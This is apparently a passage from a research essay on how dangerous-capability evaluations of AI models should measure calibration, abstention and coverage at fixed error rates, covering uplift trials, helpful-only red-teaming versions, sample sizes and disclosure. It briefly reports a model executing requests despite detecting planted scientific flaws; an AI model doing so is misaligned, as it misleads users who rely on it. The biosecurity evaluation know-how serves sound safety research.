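If a weakness counts as evidence that a model is less dangerous, removing it should count as evidence that the model is more dangerous. If a new model matched Mythos 5.1 in every respect except that it labeled its guesses, a chemist could accept the sourced figures and recalculate only the guesses. The model's score on a knowledge test would not change, but part of the case for keeping it below CB-2 would no longer apply.

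That would not necessarily put the model over the threshold. Anthropic lists four disqualifying weaknesses, and a model with no new ideas might be unable to replace a world-leading expert however accurately it reported its uncertainty. The cards don't state how much weight each weakness carries, so an outsider can't tell whether better calibration alone would change the finding.

Only better discrimination and better judgement about experiments bear on the weaknesses reported in the system cards, and they would help with different ones. Better discrimination would help the chemist separate sourced figures from invented ones. Rescaling a model's stated confidence would lower its ECE but leave the chemist unable to do this.

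Some of the improvement might require no new knowledge of biology. Outside red-teamers found that Mythos 5 often detected scientific flaws planted in a request but carried out the request anyway. A developer could remove part of this weakness by training a model to mention such flaws, perhaps to make it more honest with ordinary users.

Anthropic's system cards already include data on honesty, but not in the section on weapons. On general factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, which accounts for wrong answers, was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. In the honesty section, wrong answers count as a fault to reduce, while in the weapons section a tendency to make hidden errors counts as a limit on misuse. Both can be right, but results on general questions don't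 show whether the model became more or less willing to guess about hazardous subjects.

### What uplift trials already capture

A defender of the current approach could reply that developers need not measure calibration separately, because the frameworks' thresholds concern how much a model helps people, which is what an uplift trial measures. If better labels helped biologists avoid errors, their protocols would have fewer critical failures. The trial would also count this benefit only to the extent that people heeded the labels, whereas a risk-coverage curve shows the results for a user who applies a confidence threshold perfectly. Adding a separate measure of calibration to the results of a good trial could count the same benefit twice.

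This reply is strong when a developer runs a suitable trial on the model it releases. But trials are slow and expensive, and Anthropic says it may omit them for models that don't advance the frontier. A model can be no more knowledgeable than its predecessor but better at indicating which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If the developer chooses which models to test based on accuracy, it may skip one whose calibration has changed.

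Small trials can also miss a meaningful change. If critical failures are independent, the number per protocol varies enough that a trial with 12 people per group could reliably detect only a difference of at least about two failures. It would probably miss a drop from 4.3 to 3.3.

The more serious difficulty is that the people in these trials often don't use the released version of the model. Anthropic runs its red teaming and uplift trials largely on "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would make the model's knowledge harder to measure. This is sensible for that purpose, but the two versions may express doubt differently. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses it found in Mythos 5.1 are somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version, although it saw similar ones in the released model. It says this modestly reduces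 its confidence in the assessment.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the trials on an earlier helpful-only version and relied on automated tests to confirm that this version's dangerous capabilities were comparable to the released model's. Those tests mostly score whether answers or designs are correct. Two versions that are right equally often would look the same on these tests, even if only one flagged its errors.

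## What evaluations and trials would have to measure

A developer could test whether two versions of a model differ in this way by measuring how well each version's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a detailed standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria. They cover the number of questions, the grading, the uncertainty in the scores and the methods used to bring out a model's full ability, but none mentions calibration, abstention or selective accuracy. *STREAM* recommends reporting a model's best run as well as its average, because a single dangerous answer could do harm, but a best run doesn't show whether a user could recognise that answer.

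### Four ways to report the same answers

A report could include four measures alongside average accuracy. The table shows them for Models A and B from the opening example, using the version of Model B that gives 96% confidence for its marked answers.

| Measure | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-coverage curve | How does the error rate change as the user keeps fewer answers? | 40% throughout | 4% at half coverage, 40% at full coverage |
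| Accuracy at fixed coverage (50%) | How many answers are right if the user needs half of the questions answered? | 60% | 96% |
| Coverage at a fixed error rate (5%) | What share of the questions can the user get answered at an acceptable risk? | 0% | 50% |
| Error among high-confidence answers (90% or more) | How often is the model wrong when it states high confidence? | No such answers | 4% |

Only the last measure depends on calibration, so it suits a user who trusts the model's stated confidence. Accuracy at fixed coverage suits cases where harm is done through many separate attempts, because the user wants many answers and each error matters little.

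Coverage at a fixed error rate suits threats in which a single error makes the project fail, because the project determines what error rate is tolerable. Someone who needs ten facts and wants a 90% chance that all are right can accept an error rate of about 1% per fact. Model B has no coverage at that rate, and ten of its marked answers would all be right only about 66% of the time. Evaluators could measure this more directly by grouping harmless questions into complete procedures and reporting how often a model keeps every answer in a procedure and gets them all right.

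Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares report some of these measures for JEV. On WMDP-Bio, 848 of its 1,273 answers (67% coverage) had at least 90% confidence, and 3.9% of those 848 were wrong. If errors were independent, ten such answers would all be right about 67% of the time. The paper doesn't give coverage at a 1% error rate, but anyone could calculate it from the released records.

A single area under the curve is a poor substitute. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. They propose dividing the number of errors among the k kept answers by all N questions instead of by k, then taking the area under that curve. Model A scores 0.20 on this measure and Model B about 0.11. Switching measures changed the ranking of confidence methods on five of their six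 data sets, so a developer's choice of area could decide which of two models looks more dangerous. Both areas also include high coverage levels that a user who can't risk an error would never choose.

### Lucky guesses and small samples

Blind guesses on a four-option test are right a quarter of the time, so three wrong guesses imply about one lucky one. If 97 of 100 kept answers are right, the model probably knew only 96 of them. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares correct for chance with a standard formula:

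- corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for guessing lowers JEV's accuracy from 63.4% to 51.2% on WMDP-Cyber, and from 40.2% to 20.8% on LitQA2. The correction uses a separate chance rate for each question because the number of options ranges from two to ten. The corrected scores can still be too high, because some guessing strategies beat chance. Always choosing the longest option, for example, gets 46% right on WMDP-Bio. A model that guessed that well and got 97 out of 100 questions right would have known only about 94 of the answers.

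A small set of kept answers is weak evidence of a low error rate, even if it contains no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in k independent answers is (1 − e)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/k. With no errors among 82 kept answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. The table shows how many kept answers an evaluator needs to support a stronger claim.

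| Errors found | Answers needed to claim under 5% | Answers needed to claim under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

ProtocolQA had only 108 questions in the JEV audit, so even a perfect score could not show that a model's error rate is below 1%. Asking each question ten times wouldn't help, because the extra answers don't measure how the model would do on other questions.

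Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* when they tested how often a filtering method exceeded its permitted error rate. They first used 50 random splits of their data, but finding no failures in 50 splits could not rule out a failure rate of about 6%. Repeating the test with 500 splits lowered that figure to 0.6%.

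### Thresholds chosen after seeing the answers

An evaluator who uses the test questions to choose a confidence threshold will usually make the model look better than it is. Suppose 5% of a model's most confident answers are wrong, scattered at random. Going down from the most confident answer, the first error comes after 19 right answers on average. If the evaluator puts the threshold just above that error, the report will always show no errors above the threshold, but 5% of new answers above it will be wrong.

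Evaluators should use one set of questions to choose the abstention threshold and another to measure the error rate. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state before a test which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent. Developers could do the same for coverage at a fixed error rate.

Using separate questions doesn't remove every problem. Salem and colleagues set thresholds meant to give at most a 5% chance that the error rate would exceed 10%. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the error rate on new questions exceeded 10% in 11% of the splits. When they moderately changed the mix of easy and hard questions, at least one group exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Their own method, which sets thresholds for each group, had no failures with Qwen3-4B in the original mix, but coverage fell from 85% to 48%. A dangerous-capability report should therefore give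 results by subject, with enough questions in each to support them.

### Grading and the choice of confidence estimate

Questions without answer options avoid lucky guesses, but someone has to grade the answers. Many evaluators use another model for this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used one model to grade answers during training and a different one for the final test, so that their models could not score well by exploiting the first grader's mistakes. Grading errors matter most when the claimed error rate is very low. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of right answers, a model whose kept answers are all right will appear to have a 2% error rate. Experts would have to check every apparent error and a sample of the accepted answers.

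The result also depends on how the evaluator estimates confidence. In the experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, no method was best for every model and set of questions. A weak estimate can make a model that can detect its own errors look like Model A. An evaluator should try every method that a capable user could, but choose the best one using a separate set of questions, for the same reason as with thresholds.

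Using the same source of confidence scores for several models can also hide differences between them. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six models on scientific claims and found accuracies between 39.5% and 40.5%. At 80% coverage, the error rates were between 49.6% and 50.6%. But one separate model supplied the confidence scores for all six, so the results don't show whether the models' own confidence was equally informative.

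### Knowledge and filtering at matched coverage

A new model may look more dangerous because it has more knowledge, because it is better at withholding wrong answers, or both. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show why a single score can't separate these. In their example, one model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second answers far more of the full set correctly (72% against about 5%), but the first gives far fewer wrong answers. These results don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

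They therefore compare models at the same coverage and divide the improvement into two parts:

- errors left = errors at the start − net errors corrected − errors withheld

"Net" means wrong answers that became right, minus right answers that became wrong. Suppose an old model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and both it and a new model keep 50 answers:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's errors at the start | 40 | 40 |
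| Net errors corrected | 0 | 8 |
| Old errors withheld | 28 | 30 |
| Errors left among the 50 kept answers | 12 | 2 |

The kept set has ten fewer errors, eight because of better answers and two because of better filtering, so most of the added danger would come from knowledge. The split is approximate because withholding an answer counts as good filtering if the old model got the question wrong, even if the new model would have got it right.

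### A trial that varies only the confidence labels

These measures show what a perfect filter could do, but only a trial with people can show what users would do. Researchers could record one model's answers to a set of harmless tasks, such as planning a routine laboratory procedure, and randomly assign participants to three groups:

- Shown: every answer carries the model's real confidence.
- Hidden: the answers carry no confidence, and the researchers remove any hedging from the text.
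- Scrambled: the answers carry the same labels, shuffled so that they contain no information.

The trial needs the scrambled group because labels affect people even when they are uninformative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when an AI system's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI displayed. Some of the effect remained when they later worked alone, so each participant should see only one kind of label. Feedback on results weakened the effect, so all three groups should get the same feedback.

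Existing studies don't settle whether labels would help. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes earlier work that found no evidence that confidence scores made people's AI-assisted predictions more accurate. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low displayed confidence made people agree with the AI less and take longer to decide. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 37.0% to only 49.8% when they saw answers from an AI that they knew was right about 76% of the time, which leaves room for improvement. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

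The main outcome should be the share of tasks in which a participant gets every step right. To imitate a project that one error would ruin, the researchers could pay only for these tasks and charge for failed attempts. They should also record how many wrong answers participants act on and how many right ones they reject. Adding a fourth group with only the internet would let them measure uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that reports of red-teaming rarely include this comparison.

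The researchers could make two additions with few extra resources. They could use the same recorded answers to calculate what a fixed confidence threshold would have achieved, which requires no new participants. They could also show half of the hidden group several recorded answers to each question, to test whether comparing the answers lets people recover the missing information.

The tasks must be easy enough for a fair share of people to finish. If 20% of people completed a task with the labels hidden and 40% with them shown, a trial would need about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 per group. The laboratory trial with novices had about 76 per group and success rates near 6%, so it probably would not have detected an effect from adding labels.

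| Result | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| The shown group completes many more tasks than the hidden and scrambled groups | Average accuracy understates the danger |
| The shown group picks better answers but completes no more tasks, and a fixed threshold would not have helped | Errors and practical obstacles still protect |
| Hiding labels harms people who see one answer, but people who can compare several do almost as well as the shown group | Models should stay honest about uncertainty |

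If confidence labels greatly helped the group that saw them in the trial, and people could easily recover hidden labels, average accuracy would understate the danger. Hiding confidence would then be a poor response, and restricting access would make more sense. Even a large benefit on harmless planning tasks would not show that users could obtain materials or do the physical work.

### Who should see the results

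Publishing these measurements could help the people they are meant to guard against. A novice usually can't work out how often a model's "90% confident" answers on a specialised subject are right. A published finding that they are almost always right on a particular hazardous topic would give the novice that information. This is a strong objection to publishing results for narrow topics and specific thresholds. It is much weaker for a broad result, such as a rise in biology accuracy from 90% to 95% at half coverage, which might help someone choose a model but wouldn't tell them which answers to trust.

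Publishing only such aggregates would let outsiders follow the trend from one model to the next. But an average over all of biology could hide a dangerous topic on which the model's confidence is unusually reliable, and outsiders could not check for this.

Governments' AI institutes could receive the detailed curves instead, though the public would have to trust that the institutes had the time and expertise to find mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports, give them to an independent body such as one of these institutes, and publish a statement from that body. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of sharing, from yes-or-no statements about internal results to full transcripts, which might contain hazardous information. The best ways of extracting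 a model's confidence may need similar care. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some work on assessing dangerous capabilities as a shared interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more of those capabilities could be sensitive.

If outside reviewers publish their findings, somebody must decide what to remove. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's promise to publish its results for giving too little detail about what it would redact. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses limits that would let a developer remove security-sensitive or commercially sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes disclosing publicly that each restriction exists and the basic reason for it, and setting a date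 or condition for reconsidering it.

A workable division would be to publish coverage at fixed error rates for broad subjects, with sample sizes and intervals, and to give the curves for narrow topics only to an institute. A reviewer with access to both could say whether the public figures fairly represent the restricted ones, and whether any narrow topic is much worse than the average.
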